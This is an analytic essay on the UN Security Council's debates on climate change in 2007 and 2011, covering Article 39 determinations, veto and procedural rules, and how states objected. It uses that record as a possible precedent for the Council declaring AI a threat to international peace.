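# Climate change in the UN Security Council as a precedent for declaring AI a threat to the peace

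## What is a threat to the peace, and who decides that there is one?

The UN Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Since 2007 its members have argued over whether that responsibility extends to climate change. They agreed a cautious statement in 2011, but Russia vetoed a draft resolution in 2021. The Council has never found climate change to be a "threat to the peace", a finding that under the UN Charter would allow it to impose sanctions or authorise the use of force. Its members have since begun to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). Like climate change, AI is a risk with no single culprit, and much of its harm is still in the future, so the climate record may offer clues about how a similar finding on AI would fare.

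### Fifteen members, nine votes and the veto

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, gives the Council fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. In Article 25, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. The Assembly can only make recommendations on matters of peace and security.

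Under Article 27, the Security Council needs nine votes to decide a procedural matter. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a single permanent member can veto a text by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members are in favour. In practice, an abstention is not a veto. Al-Jbori (2026), in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, notes that all four resolutions adopted on the Gaza war since October 2023 passed because one or more permanent members abstained instead of voting no.

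The Charter doesn't list which matters are procedural, and in the early years members disagreed about this so often that the Council sometimes voted on whether a question was procedural before voting on the question itself. Over time, members came to accept that putting an item on the agenda and inviting someone to speak are procedural. According to *In Hindsight* (2018), by the research organisation Security Council Report, the Council held 21 procedural votes between 1990 and 2017, and 18 of the motions passed. At least one permanent member voted against 17 of those 18, so nearly all of them would have failed if the veto applied to procedural votes.

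Members fight over the agenda because adopting it is the first business of any formal meeting. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, call this step the "chokepoint" for a member that wants to stop a meeting. In January 2022 Russia tried to block a meeting on the build-up of its own troops at the Ukrainian border, but the meeting went ahead after ten members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and three abstained. Attempts to block a meeting do sometimes succeed. In 2018 a proposal to hear the UN human rights commissioner on Syria won eight votes, one too few, so he gave his briefing at a hastily arranged informal meeting instead.

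Later in 2018 China, Russia and two other members objected to a briefing on Myanmar by the chair of a fact-finding mission that the UN's Human Rights Council had set up. They argued that hearing it would erode the mandates of that body and of the General Assembly. This encroachment objection, the complaint that the Security Council is taking over matters that the Charter gives to other bodies, recurs throughout the climate debates. It failed in this case, when the agenda passed with exactly the nine votes it needed. A permanent member that wants to keep a subject out of the Security Council altogether thus has to find six others who will not vote for the meeting.

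### Article 39 and its missing definition

Article 39 opens Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on coercive action. Under it, the Council determines whether a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists, and then makes recommendations or decides on measures. The Charter does not define any of the three terms. According to Al-Jbori, the drafters of 1945 were thinking of one state attacking another, and the Council later went well beyond that, to apartheid in South Africa, the atrocities in Rwanda and the collapse of order in Haiti.

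The best-known judicial ruling on how much freedom the Council has here came from a criminal case. Duško Tadić, a defendant before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), argued that the tribunal had no power to try him because the Council, which had created it in 1993 under Chapter VII, had no power to create a court. In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), the appeals judges held that they could examine whether the tribunal had been lawfully created, since their own jurisdiction depended on it. They then found that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, both in determining that a threat exists and in choosing a response. But they denied that the Council is "unbound by law", since states set it up by treaty, and held that it must at least stay within the Purposes and Principles of the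 Charter. They added that an act of aggression is easier to assess in legal terms, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept".

The judges did not examine the limits further because the case did not require it. Fighting in the former Yugoslavia had begun long before the Council acted, and by the time of the appeal Tadić no longer disputed that there was a threat. The decision is therefore good authority that an outer limit exists, but it gives very little help in locating it. No court routinely checks whether the Council has stayed within that limit. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has said it has no general power to review UN organs' decisions, and the ICTY judges claimed only an incidental power to do so, for cases in which a court has to settle its own jurisdiction.

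Al-Jbori concludes that if a threat to the peace is whatever the five permanent members can agree to call one, Article 39 works "less as a legal standard than as a voting outcome". This slightly overstates the permanent members' control, because a determination needs nine votes, so at least four elected members must also agree. But it seems roughly right as a description of how the Council makes determinations, or fails to.

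### What a determination opens

Under Article 40 the Council can call on the parties to a conflict to take provisional measures, such as a ceasefire or a withdrawal of troops, to keep the situation from getting worse. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, and mentions breaking off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. The ICTY judges read these as examples only, and so concluded that the article also allows the Council to set up a criminal court. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, the UN's own guide to Council practice, adds arms embargoes, travel bans, financial restrictions and a fund to compensate for damage from an invasion.

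If such measures would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 allows the Council to use force. The Council has no army because states never made the agreements to supply troops that the Charter foresaw, so it authorises peacekeepers, coalitions or regional organisations to use force. The Charter forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but this does not prevent enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

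Governments are cautious about using the word "threat" even when nobody is proposing sanctions. In 1965, for example, when a white minority government in Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain, Council members could not agree on whether to call the situation a threat to international peace. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) suggests that some of them feared the label would lead first to mandatory sanctions and then to demands for force. Many drafts of the period therefore expressed growing pressure without using the language of Chapter VII.

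Diplomats still use substitutes for the Charter's wording. In a 2006 resolution on North Korea, the Council affirmed that the country's missile launches "jeopardize peace, security and stability in the region". That phrase is not in the Charter. Since the South African resolutions of the 1960s and 1970s, members seem to have taken such wording to mean that the Council is staying outside Chapter VII.

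### From a debate to binding measures

The Council can therefore respond to a danger with more or less force. The table sets out the main steps, from weakest to strongest.

| Step | What it takes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (an "open debate" if states outside the Council may also speak) | Nine votes if a member objects; no veto | Governments put their positions on record |
| Presidential statement, which the Council's president reads out | Agreement of all fifteen members; no vote | A shared view, with no legal obligations |
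| Thematic resolution, on a general subject and not on one country | Nine votes and no veto | Usually appeals to states and requests to the UN's own staff |
| Determination under Article 39 | Nine votes and no veto | Access to Chapter VII |
| Binding measures | Nine votes and no veto | States have to comply |

The order is by legal weight, which does not exactly match political difficulty. Any of the fifteen members can block a presidential statement, including the ten that have no veto, whereas a resolution can pass without the support of six members as long as no permanent member votes against it. Security Council Report found no presidential statement that members clearly meant to be binding, but members still bargain over the wording. In 2008 France proposed a statement calling on states to support the government of Chad by "all necessary means", the phrase usually used to authorise force.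 Others objected, and the members settled on support "in conformity with the United Nations Charter".

A thematic resolution can discuss the security risks of a subject at length without determining that it is a threat to the peace. The Council uses "urges" and "invites" to exhort and normally uses "decides" to bind, while "calls upon" can do either. Security Council Report describes an effort to make three elements standard in any text with binding provisions: an express determination, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides". The Council has not always included all three. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on Iran under Article 41 without an express determination, and in 2001 it determined that the situation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was a threat without mentioning Chapter VII.

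A determination need not lead to any measures. The ICTY judges held that the Council may follow a determination with recommendations, as if it were still acting under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. In *Resolution 1377* (November 2001), the Council's only decision was to adopt a declaration by its member states' ministers, which called international terrorism "one of the most serious threats" to peace in the new century. In 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to peace, but imposed no sanctions.

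Whether the Council can bind states without a determination under Article 39 has long been disputed. In a 1971 advisory opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that it can. France and the United Kingdom insisted that only such a determination makes a decision binding, though the United Kingdom had argued the opposite before the same court in 1949, in a dispute with Albania. Security Council Report agrees with the court about binding decisions in general, but it treats Chapter VII powers as indispensable for sanctions and the use of force.

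Most determinations concern a particular conflict, but the Council has also made general ones. In *Resolution 1373* (2001), adopted unanimously 17 days after the 11 September attacks, it called "any act of international terrorism" a threat to international peace and security and obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In *Resolution 1540* (2004), also adopted unanimously, it made the same finding about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describe resolution 1540 as "legislative" because the Council was making law in an area that states usually settle by agreement.

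### What counts as a precedent

Unlike a court in some legal systems, the Council does not have to follow its own past decisions, but its practice still matters in two looser ways.

Judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY) reasoned that a civil war can be a threat to the peace because the Council had treated civil wars that way, in the Congo in the 1960s and later in Liberia and Somalia, and because UN members at large had accepted or even encouraged it. On this view, what the Council does repeatedly becomes legal evidence of what Article 39 means if UN members generally accept it.

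The other kind of precedent is political. States cite earlier texts, drafters copy them, and a text that passed once shows what members were then willing to accept. The phrase "acting under Chapter VII" spread in this way, and Security Council Report traces it to the negotiations over Rhodesia. In April 1968 Algeria, Ethiopia, India, Pakistan and Senegal began a draft with the phrase, and their draft would have made a broader use of force possible. The United Kingdom answered with a narrower draft limited to Articles 39 and 41. The compromise was largely British in substance but kept the five states' opening words, which many later resolutions, especially on sanctions, have repeated. Weak texts can also support stronger ones. In resolution 1540, for example, the Council reaffirmed a presidential statement issued twelve years earlier, in January 1992.

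Council members sometimes resist a small step because of what it might lead to. In 2018, Russia proposed that a representative of a breakaway region of Ukraine brief the Council. Sweden objected on behalf of six members that this would "set a dangerous precedent" (Sievers and Daws).

The Security Council's meetings on human rights in North Korea give a fair idea of how strong a precedent is. China objected to the first meeting in 2014, but eleven members voted to hold it. China objected again in each of the next three years, and twice the meeting went ahead with the minimum of nine votes. In August 2023 the Council met on the subject and nobody asked for a vote. Ten months later China and Russia objected, and lost by twelve votes to two. A decade of practice had probably made the meeting easier to hold, but members could still object to it.

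A failed draft is a weaker precedent than an adopted resolution. Russia's veto in 2021 is evidence of what governments would accept at the time and what reasons they gave. It does not establish that the Council lacks the power to call climate change a threat to the peace, and even less that it would lack the power to call AI one.

There is little direct work on what the climate record predicts for AI. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, counts the implications of AI for determinations under Article 39 among the points that "remain underdeveloped". The centre also argues that states designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct, which conflicts involving AI often lack. Climate change lacks them too, which is the main reason to expect AI to meet the same resistance. A finding on AI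 should face that resistance if governments opposed the climate texts because they reject general findings about diffuse dangers. If their reasons had more to do with climate policy itself, the climate record is a much poorer guide, and the unanimous votes on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction may be a better one.

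## What happened when the Council first debated climate change in 2007?

The Council first debated climate change on 17 April 2007. The United Kingdom used its turn in the monthly rotating presidency to call an open debate on "energy, security and climate", chaired by its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett. A debate is the mildest step the Council can take on a subject, but two large groups of developing countries wrote to protest before the meeting began. They complained that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies, and Russia has since made the same complaint about AI.

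### What the British asked for

Jones Parry (2007), the British ambassador to the UN, told the other members in *Energy, Security and Climate* that there would be "no formal outcome". He was introducing a concept paper, the note in which a Council president explains a meeting's purpose. According to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 2* (2007), the British listed six areas in which climate change might affect conflict: border disputes, migration, energy supplies, shortages of other resources such as water, farmland and fish, stress within societies, and humanitarian crises. They asked members which risks mattered most, whether there were new ones, what the Council could contribute to conflict prevention across the UN, and how the UN's staff could keep the Council better informed. They did not ask the Council to discuss how to cut emissions.

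Energy was in the debate's title because the British argued that countries' growing dependence on fossil fuels might speed up climate change, whose combined effects might raise the risk of conflict. Energy supplies were also one of the six areas at risk. Including energy made the argument more complete, but it gave opponents something else to object to, because developing countries regard energy as essential to ending poverty and did not want the Council discussing that either.

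The British relied for their authority on resolution 1625 on conflict prevention, which the Council had adopted at a meeting of heads of state and government in 2005. In it, the Council reaffirmed that promoting sustainable development is one way to prevent conflict, and the British treated climate change as a sustainable development issue. This was slightly awkward, because the objectors classed it the same way and concluded that the Council should not deal with it.

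Russia and China had doubted whether the Council could usefully address climate change within its mandate. In Security Council Report's view, the British largely met these doubts by limiting the debate to the effects on security and by recognising the primary role of other bodies, above all the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which nearly all states negotiate on climate. It also helped that the British proposed no action. The debate produced no result, but the Council probably could not otherwise have held it without a fight.

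The British did hope the debate would show, less formally, wide agreement that aspects of climate change "may pose potential threats to international peace and security". That phrase contains both "may" and "potential", so it falls well short of a determination under Article 39.

### Beckett's case

No member forced a vote on whether to meet. According to the official record, the Council took up the item "in accordance with the understanding reached in its prior consultations" and, without objection, invited states from outside the Council to speak (UN Security Council, 2007). The United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007) reports "over 50 speakers" and lists 55 states, comprising the fifteen members and 40 others, in addition to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. A United Nations (2007) article published in June also gives a figure of 55 countries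 and calls it a record for a thematic debate.

Beckett began by saying that recent scientific evidence confirmed or exceeded the worst fears about climate change. She expected flooding, disease and famine to drive people from their homes on an unprecedented scale. Drought and crop failure could increase competition for food, water and energy, and economic disruption would add to the strain. Climate change therefore made many existing threats worse, she argued, including conflict. She concluded that because the Council is responsible for peace and security, its members should recognise climate change's effect on security and start to build a shared understanding of it.

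This is the argument that climate change is a "threat multiplier", which worsens existing causes of conflict but is not a separate threat itself. The United Nations article quotes the phrase from a report on American national security, and adds that an unstable climate would produce more of the tensions that the Council deals with every day. The argument is easier to defend than the claim that climate change causes wars by itself. But it also makes a determination harder to justify, because the Council can deal with the conflict and leave climate change to others.

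Ban made a similar case. He was most worried about places that already suffered from conflict, poverty, weak institutions and disease, where shortages of food and water could turn peaceful competition into violence. Floods and droughts could also set off large migrations, which might polarise societies and leave them less able to settle disputes peacefully. He called these scenarios "alarming, though not alarmist".

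The step from scarcity to violence is the hardest one to prove, and much of what speakers offered in support was prediction. Italy's representative cited an estimate that environmental damage might displace 50 million people by 2010. Ghana's ambassador, L.K. Christian, gave a current example. He said that the spread of the Sahara had caused cross-border problems, and that there were credible reports of nomadic Fulani herders buying assault rifles to confront farming communities that had lost patience with their cattle. He wanted the Council to assess such dangers periodically. His example was much more concrete than the predictions, but it was an ordinary regional conflict, which the Council could address without saying anything general about the climate.

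### The encroachment objection

The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing states that dates from the Cold War, was the first to write. In the Non-Aligned Movement's *Letter dated 12 April 2007 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2007), Cuba complained on its behalf of the Council's "continued encroachment" on the functions and powers of other UN organs. Four days later came the Group of 77 and China's *Letter dated 16 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2007). The Group of 77 is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries and had about 130 members by then. Its argument runs as follows:

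1. The Charter makes the Council responsible for peace and security. It gives other matters, including economic and social development, to the General Assembly and to the Economic and Social Council, a separate UN body.
2. Energy and climate change are vital for sustainable development.
3. Responsibility for sustainable development belongs to those two bodies and the ones under them, such as the UN Environment Programme.
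4. States already have a binding treaty on climate change, the UNFCCC, and its Kyoto Protocol, which sets emission targets for developed countries. They foresaw no role for the Security Council in this.
5. When the Council takes up such subjects anyway, it distorts the Charter, infringes the authority of the other bodies and compromises the rights of the UN's general membership.

Pakistan's representative, Farukh Amil, repeated much of this in the debate. An Inter Press Service report from that day, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Security Council open debate*, describes his speech as challenging the meeting's legitimacy.

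The argument's third step does not follow from its second. Climate change can be both vital for development and dangerous to peace, and the Charter does not confine a problem to one heading. The Charter even provides for some overlap, since the General Assembly can make recommendations on peace and security. To exclude the Council altogether, the objectors would have to show that climate change has no real bearing on peace, and they did not try to.

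The group's point about the rights of other states is stronger. Nearly every government has a seat in the climate negotiations, whereas the Council has only fifteen members. If the Council ever moved from debate to binding measures, most states would have to obey rules about energy and growth that they had no part in making. The permanent members, which include the two largest emitters, China and the United States, could veto anything they disliked. A debate imposes no rules, but the group was thinking ahead and closed by hoping that the meeting would not "create a precedent".

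Much of the letter concerns climate policy rather than how the UN divides its work. The group called on developed countries to meet their Kyoto Protocol commitments, and on countries outside the protocol to join it. It asked for money, technology and help building expertise. It also appealed to "common but differentiated responsibility", the principle that all states have a duty to deal with environmental damage but developed countries have a greater one. Developing countries had a practical reason to keep the subject under the UNFCCC, because it contains that principle and the UN Charter does not.

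How far the objection would apply to AI depends partly on which of these motives mattered more. The constitutional complaint predates the climate debate, as Security Council Report notes that members of the group voiced similar reservations in 2006, when the Council debated peacekeeping and procurement. This suggests that many governments would object to the Council taking up almost any subject they regard as the Assembly's. But the demands about emissions and finance belong to the climate negotiations, and there is no reason to expect them in the same form elsewhere.

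The Non-Aligned Movement's record also suggests that the dispute was more about who should decide than about whether climate change is related to security. In a September 2006 letter to the Secretary-General, the movement had itself included climate change among peace and security issues. Its members on the Council were prepared to support the British debate, though the movement as a whole then protested against it.

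### Prevention, and the claim that talking takes nothing away

Slovakia's foreign minister, Ján Kubiš, gave the fullest legal answer of the morning. He accepted that security was only one part of the climate agenda and that other bodies, including the General Assembly, were already dealing with it. But under resolution 1625 the Council was supposed to address the root causes of armed conflict, and he thought it could count climate change among those causes without exceeding its mandate.

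This reply to the charge of encroachment is partly circular, because the Council wrote resolution 1625 itself. The Charter offers better support. Article 1 includes the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" among the UN's purposes, and prevention makes little sense if the Council has to wait until fighting starts. This still leaves open how remote a cause of conflict the Council may act on. Almost any serious social problem could contribute to a war somewhere, so prevention needs some limit to preserve the Charter's division of labour.

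Beckett answered that the Council was not trying to pre-empt the Assembly, the Economic and Social Council or other agencies. She said these bodies would make the decisions, and would make better ones if they understood how climate change affected security. Italy's representative offered the debate as "food for thought" for the competent forums. Basile Ikouebe of Congo, an elected member of the Council, shared the Group of 77's concerns about the functions of UN bodies, but still wanted the Council to sound the alarm and leave details and strategies to others.

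This seems right about the meeting itself, which changed no state's obligations, but it does not fully answer the worry about precedent. The Council's experience with HIV/AIDS shows that a debate without an outcome can lead to a resolution within months. In January 2000 the United States arranged a debate on what the epidemic meant for peace and security in Africa, a subject that governments had until then treated mainly as one of public health. That debate also had no immediate outcome, but by July the Council had adopted resolution 1308, which encouraged voluntary testing and counselling for peacekeeping troops, and later peace missions took up the subject in their work. However, the Council was dealing with its own peacekeepers and did not take over health policy, so the example partly supports both sides. Security Council Report thought that climate change might similarly appear in resolutions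 on particular countries.

### China, Russia, the United States and India

China was the permanent member that most openly opposed debating climate change in the Council. Its representative conceded that climate change could have "certain security implications" but said it was in essence a sustainable development issue. He argued that the Council lacked the professional competence to handle it, and that too few states took part for the Council to reach proposals most states could accept. These objections are more practical than the Group of 77's reading of the Charter. The Council could address the objection about competence by hearing from scientists. Open debates partly address the one about participation, though states outside the Council still have no vote.

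Before the meeting, Russia had raised a narrower doubt, about whether the subject fitted the Council's mandate, but it let the debate go ahead. India was one of the 40 states from outside the Council that took part. The Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement had already objected on behalf of their members, including India.

The United States expressed no public reservations about the debate. At his Senate confirmation hearing to become ambassador to the UN, Zalmay Khalilzad had said he wanted to promote effective approaches to climate and clean energy, including through the Security Council, and that these should support economic growth. The United States was also among the governments that had not ratified the Kyoto Protocol and that the Group of 77 wanted to join. A security debate that ended without a text put no pressure on it to ratify.

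### The island states

For small island states, the main danger was the loss of their territory. Papua New Guinea's representative spoke for the Pacific Islands Forum, although his country also belongs to the Group of 77. He said that climate change threatened small islands no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations. He expected that Pacific countries were likely to see people displaced much as they are by war, and that the damage to identity and social cohesion could cause as much resentment as any refugee crisis. He described the Council as "the paramount international forum available to us".

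The Forum did not expect the Council to become involved in the UNFCCC negotiations, and on this important point it agreed with the Group of 77. But it wanted the Council to keep climate change under continuous review and to consider what happens to sovereignty and legal rights when a state loses land, resources and people. These questions concern the survival of states, which is much closer to the Council's usual business than emission targets are.

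But the Forum also expected the Council to ensure that all countries helped solve the problem in proportion to their resources and capacities. This proportionality resembles the principle of differentiated responsibility that the Group of 77 wanted to protect. Yet by checking whether each country was doing enough, the Council would be supervising climate policy, as the larger developing countries feared. The island states thus accepted the UNFCCC's place in the negotiations but asked the Council for much more than the British had. In 2011 the Pacific island state of Nauru turned such expectations into specific proposals.

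Support for the debate extended beyond island states, and at least one island state had reservations about the Council's role. Ghana and Congo, both members of the Group of 77 with seats on the Council, welcomed the discussion. Singapore, an island state also in the group, took a middle position. Its representative did not want the Council to play a key role, but he could not deny it "some sort of a role" because he thought it obvious that climate change would eventually affect peace and security. He admitted that the link might be hard to quantify. Large groups at the UN often speak through one agreed text, and the Group of 77's text concealed considerable disagreement about how much the venue mattered.

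The meeting closed at 6.35 p.m. without a statement or a resolution. Members had not agreed whether climate change was itself a threat to the peace or only made other threats worse, and China and the Group of 77 still regarded it as a development issue. Many delegations had called for a global summit on climate change, which would have moved the subject to a forum that included every state. The Council had nevertheless spent a full day on it, and anyone who wanted to keep it out in future would have to explain why the 2007 debate had been a mistake.

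## What did the Council agree about climate change in 2011?

The Council returned to climate change on 20 July 2011, during Germany's presidency, and this time its members agreed on a presidential statement, which all fifteen, including Russia and China, had to accept. The Council expressed concern that climate change might eventually worsen some existing threats to peace. It did not call climate change a threat in its own right, although Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had done so at the start of the meeting.

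### Germany's second attempt

By 2011 the encroachment objection had become harder to maintain. Two years earlier the General Assembly had adopted by consensus resolution 63/281, which the Pacific island states had proposed. In it the Assembly invited the "relevant organs" of the UN to do more about climate change, "including its possible security implications", within their own mandates. Supporters of a Security Council debate could now argue that the Assembly had asked for one. But the Assembly had not named the Security Council, and Russia pointed out that Ban's follow-up report, which described climate change as a threat multiplier, did not mention the Council either.

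Germany won over Russia and China, as well as Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Africa, which were then elected members. Weinlich recounts in *Climate change before the UN Security Council* (2011) that the Germans repeatedly said the debate would not replace the climate negotiations and that they were not asking the Council to take direct action.

Germany's concept note dealt mainly with rising seas and food shortages. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications* (2011), the note named seven countries on the Council's agenda, including Afghanistan, Haiti and Somalia, where nearly half or more of the labour force worked in agriculture. Droughts and floods there could set back efforts to rebuild after war. This tied a very general subject to work the Council was already doing. Elsewhere Germany wrote that food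 insecurity caused by climate change "may create a threat to international peace and security", a stronger claim than the Council's members ever agreed to.

### Who held out, and why

Russia and China had accepted a debate, but they rejected any presidential statement. Weinlich writes that on the morning of the meeting it was still unclear whether the Council would issue one.

Susan Rice, the American ambassador, spoke as if the attempt had already failed. In the extract printed in The Center for Climate & Security's *UN Security Council Strengthens the Climate and Security Link (Sort Of)*, she complained that members could not agree on even a simple statement that climate change could affect peace and security. She said that dozens of countries whose existence was in danger had asked for the Council's understanding, and that because of "the refusal of a few" the Council was in effect telling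 them "tough luck". She called this "pathetic" and "a dereliction of duty". The British ambassador still hoped for agreement, while the French ambassador regretted that the Council was not ready to speak collectively.

Wang Min, China's representative, largely repeated his country's 2007 position and added that the Council lacked the means and resources to deal with climate change. Russia had mainly questioned in 2007 whether the subject fell within the Council's mandate, but now it also disputed the evidence. Its representative said that Ban's report contained no "serious arguments" for putting climate change on the Council's agenda, that it relied on hypotheticals, and that there was too little empirical data to establish a correlation. He expected regular reviews by the Council to produce only more political disagreement.

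The other speakers' evidence did not fully answer him. Achim Steiner, the head of the UN Environment Programme, said that competition for scarce land and water, made worse by regional changes in climate, was already a key factor in local conflicts in Darfur, Chad, northern Kenya and the Central African Republic. He added that the Council had sent ten peacekeeping operations, costing $35 billion, to countries where natural resources had played a key role in the conflict. But natural resources include oil and diamonds, so this is weak evidence about the climate. Sudan's representative called drought and desertification the main cause of the war in Darfur, but his government was a party to that war and had an obvious interest in blaming drought.

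Egypt's ambassador, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, said the debate should not lead to any outcome "that undermines the authority of the relevant bodies", according to Global Issues' *Security Council Won't Take Stand on Climate Change*. Taken literally, that wording still allowed a mild text. In the official record, the UN Security Council's *6587th meeting* (2011), Kuwait's representative went further on behalf of the Arab states and asked for no presidential statement, press statement or action.

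Bolivia accepted that climate change had a security dimension but did not trust the Council to deal with it. Its representative pointed out that the largest emitters were permanent members, and asked whether the Council could ever adopt sanctions or reparations against them. Those members could veto either measure. The Caribbean Community, whose fourteen members include islands at risk from the sea, also wanted the Council to read its mandate strictly and "do a small number of things well".

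Some governments doubted that climate change was the right kind of danger for the Council. Brazil's representative said that environmental effects did not threaten peace on their own, and Japan's representative said that climate change had a different time span from armed conflict. Mexico's representative thought climate change was far from a threat "in the traditional sense", but warned that the Council would probably have to act one day if climate policy failed. Governments could raise the same doubts about a text on AI, along with Russia's complaint about evidence, because none of these objections depends on climate policy. The many demands that day for money, technology and new commitments under the Kyoto Protocol would not apply to AI in the same way.

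Late in the afternoon the German ambassador, Peter Wittig, who was chairing the meeting, interrupted the list of speakers to read out an agreed statement, which he called "good news". Venezuela's representative protested that eleven delegations, including his own, had not yet spoken, and saw this as another example of the Council's exclusive decision-making. The interruption was at least tactless, since many states had spent the day complaining that the Council did not represent them.

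### The sentence about threats to peace

Only one of the statement's eight paragraphs connects climate change in general with threats to international peace and security. In it, the members expressed concern, in heavily qualified terms, that "possible adverse effects of climate change may, in the long run ...".

The word "possible" left open whether there would be any adverse effects at all, and "may" left open whether such effects would matter for peace. Given the evidence, it was reasonable to be uncertain about conflict, and "may" was enough to express that, but there was much less reason to doubt the physical effects. Steiner reminded the Council that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, had called the Earth's warming "unequivocal" four years earlier.

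The phrase "in the long run" puts the danger in the future, although many speakers had described it as present. The UN had declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia that same day. Ireland's representative said that all 1,500 people of the Carteret Islands, in Papua New Guinea, had already had to leave for Bougainville. Under Article 39, the Council determines that a threat exists. A danger that may arise in the long run is a good reason for prevention, but it is hard to describe as an existing threat.

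With the words "aggravate" and "existing", the Council described climate change only as something that worsens other threats to peace, such as wars it already deals with, and not as a threat in itself. The British wording of 2007, "may pose potential threats", was also heavily hedged, but it would have made climate change the source of the threat.

Finally, "certain" limits the sentence to some threats, which the members did not identify. A government that wanted to keep climate change out of the discussion of a particular conflict could therefore accept the sentence and still deny that it applied.

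According to JURIST's *Security Council declares global warming threat to international security*, Russia pushed for the phrase "possible security implications". It occurs four times in the statement. The General Assembly had used the same words in resolution 63/281, which Russia said it had joined as a compromise, so the phrase was probably easy for everyone to accept.

### Other bodies, lost territory and "contextual information"

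Four of the statement's eight paragraphs are about the work of other bodies. The Council recognised that the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council have responsibility for "sustainable development issues, including climate change". The Group of 77 had also classified climate change as a sustainable development issue in 2007. But the Council did not call the two bodies' responsibility exclusive, or even primary, so it did not rule out a role for itself.

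They also quoted resolution 63/281 at length, endorsing the UNFCCC as "the key instrument for addressing climate change" and bringing the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which the Group of 77 had defended in 2007, into a Security Council text. But the quotation also includes the Assembly's invitation to other UN organs, which supporters of a larger role for the Council could cite.

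The paragraph on rising seas is in some ways the strongest. In it the Council expressed concern that "possible security implications" may arise when states lose territory to the sea, particularly small, low-lying island states. The Council was tentative about the consequences for security, but not about whether land would disappear. It also left out the qualifier "in the long run" and did not limit the concern to climate change aggravating existing threats. But it wrote of "security implications" and avoided the word "threat", much as it had avoided the Charter's language over North Korea's missiles in 2006.

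The Council made only one request, in the last paragraph of the statement. It asked the Secretary-General to ensure that his reports included "contextual information" on matters such as the possible security implications of climate change, when these drive a conflict, make a Council mandate harder to carry out or endanger the consolidation of peace. The Council had made almost the same request about social and economic issues in a presidential statement in February 2011.

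The request covers only matters already under the Council's consideration, so it does not help an island that is losing its land but is at peace. It is also slightly circular, because it applies only once the Secretary-General's staff know that climate change is driving a conflict, and the information is largely meant to help them find that out. Denmark had supported regular reports on climate and security, which would have avoided both problems. The request still gave UN staff the Council's authority to raise the subject, and members later used similar language in resolutions on particular countries.

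### A threat, or something that makes threats worse?

Ban had told the Council that climate change exacerbates threats and is itself "a threat to international peace and security". Most governments that supported the debate preferred the weaker term "threat multiplier".

Whether climate change is a threat or a threat multiplier affects what the Council would act on. If it is a multiplier, the Council can treat a war over grazing land like any other war. Calling climate change itself a threat would make greenhouse gas emissions the obvious thing to act on, and governments would soon be discussing the sanctions that Bolivia's representative had asked about. A large emitter can therefore accept that climate change worsens conflicts and still firmly oppose calling it a threat. Steiner thought the distinction mattered less and less, and that the real question was how to manage the risks. He may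 well have been right about practical planning, but the distinction still matters legally because the Council must identify a threat to the peace before it can declare one under Article 39.

Rising seas are hard to fit into the account of climate change as a threat multiplier, because they can make a country uninhabitable without any war. Palau's representative argued that although the causes were new, the effects endangered the sovereignty and territorial integrity of states and so "fit squarely within the Council's traditional mandate". The Charter protects territorial integrity against other states, and it is unclear whether losing land to the sea counts as a violation. Still, if any part of climate change is a threat in itself, rising seas are the best candidate.

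Ban could argue for the stronger description, but only the Council can make a determination, and its members chose not to repeat his words. JURIST, a legal news service, wrongly announced that the Council "declares" global warming a threat. The members expressed concern but determined nothing, and the only threats to peace in their text are existing ones that climate change may worsen. The mistake is understandable, because the United Nations press release printed Ban's claim directly below its headline about the statement. JURIST also read the passage on contextual information as affirming that depleted resources had caused several conflicts, but the members had only asked for information in cases where such issues drive conflict.

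The Inter Press Service report that Global Issues reproduced erred in the other direction. Under a headline saying that the Council "won't take stand", it reported that members had failed to agree on a statement recognising climate change as an issue of international peace and security. This is roughly true of the statement Rice wanted, but the report did not mention that members had adopted a weaker one. It quoted Rice's complaint and was probably based on the morning's speeches.

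### What the Pacific islands asked for

Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, spoke for the Pacific's small island states and for the Maldives, Seychelles and Timor-Leste. He had set out his requests in the *New York Times* two days earlier. He wanted the Council to formally recognise climate change as a threat to international peace and security, as great as nuclear proliferation or terrorism. The comparison was well chosen, because the Council had already made general determinations about both. He also asked for a special representative on climate and security, and for an assessment of whether the UN could cope with a crisis of this size. Like the Pacific Islands Forum in 2007, he did not want the Council to take over the climate negotiations, and he insisted that the UNFCCC remain the primary forum for them.

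The Council granted none of Stephen's three requests. He got the sentence about existing threats and the paragraph on lost territory instead of recognition, and extra information in reports that the Secretary-General was already writing instead of a special representative. The members did not mention the UN's capacity to respond.

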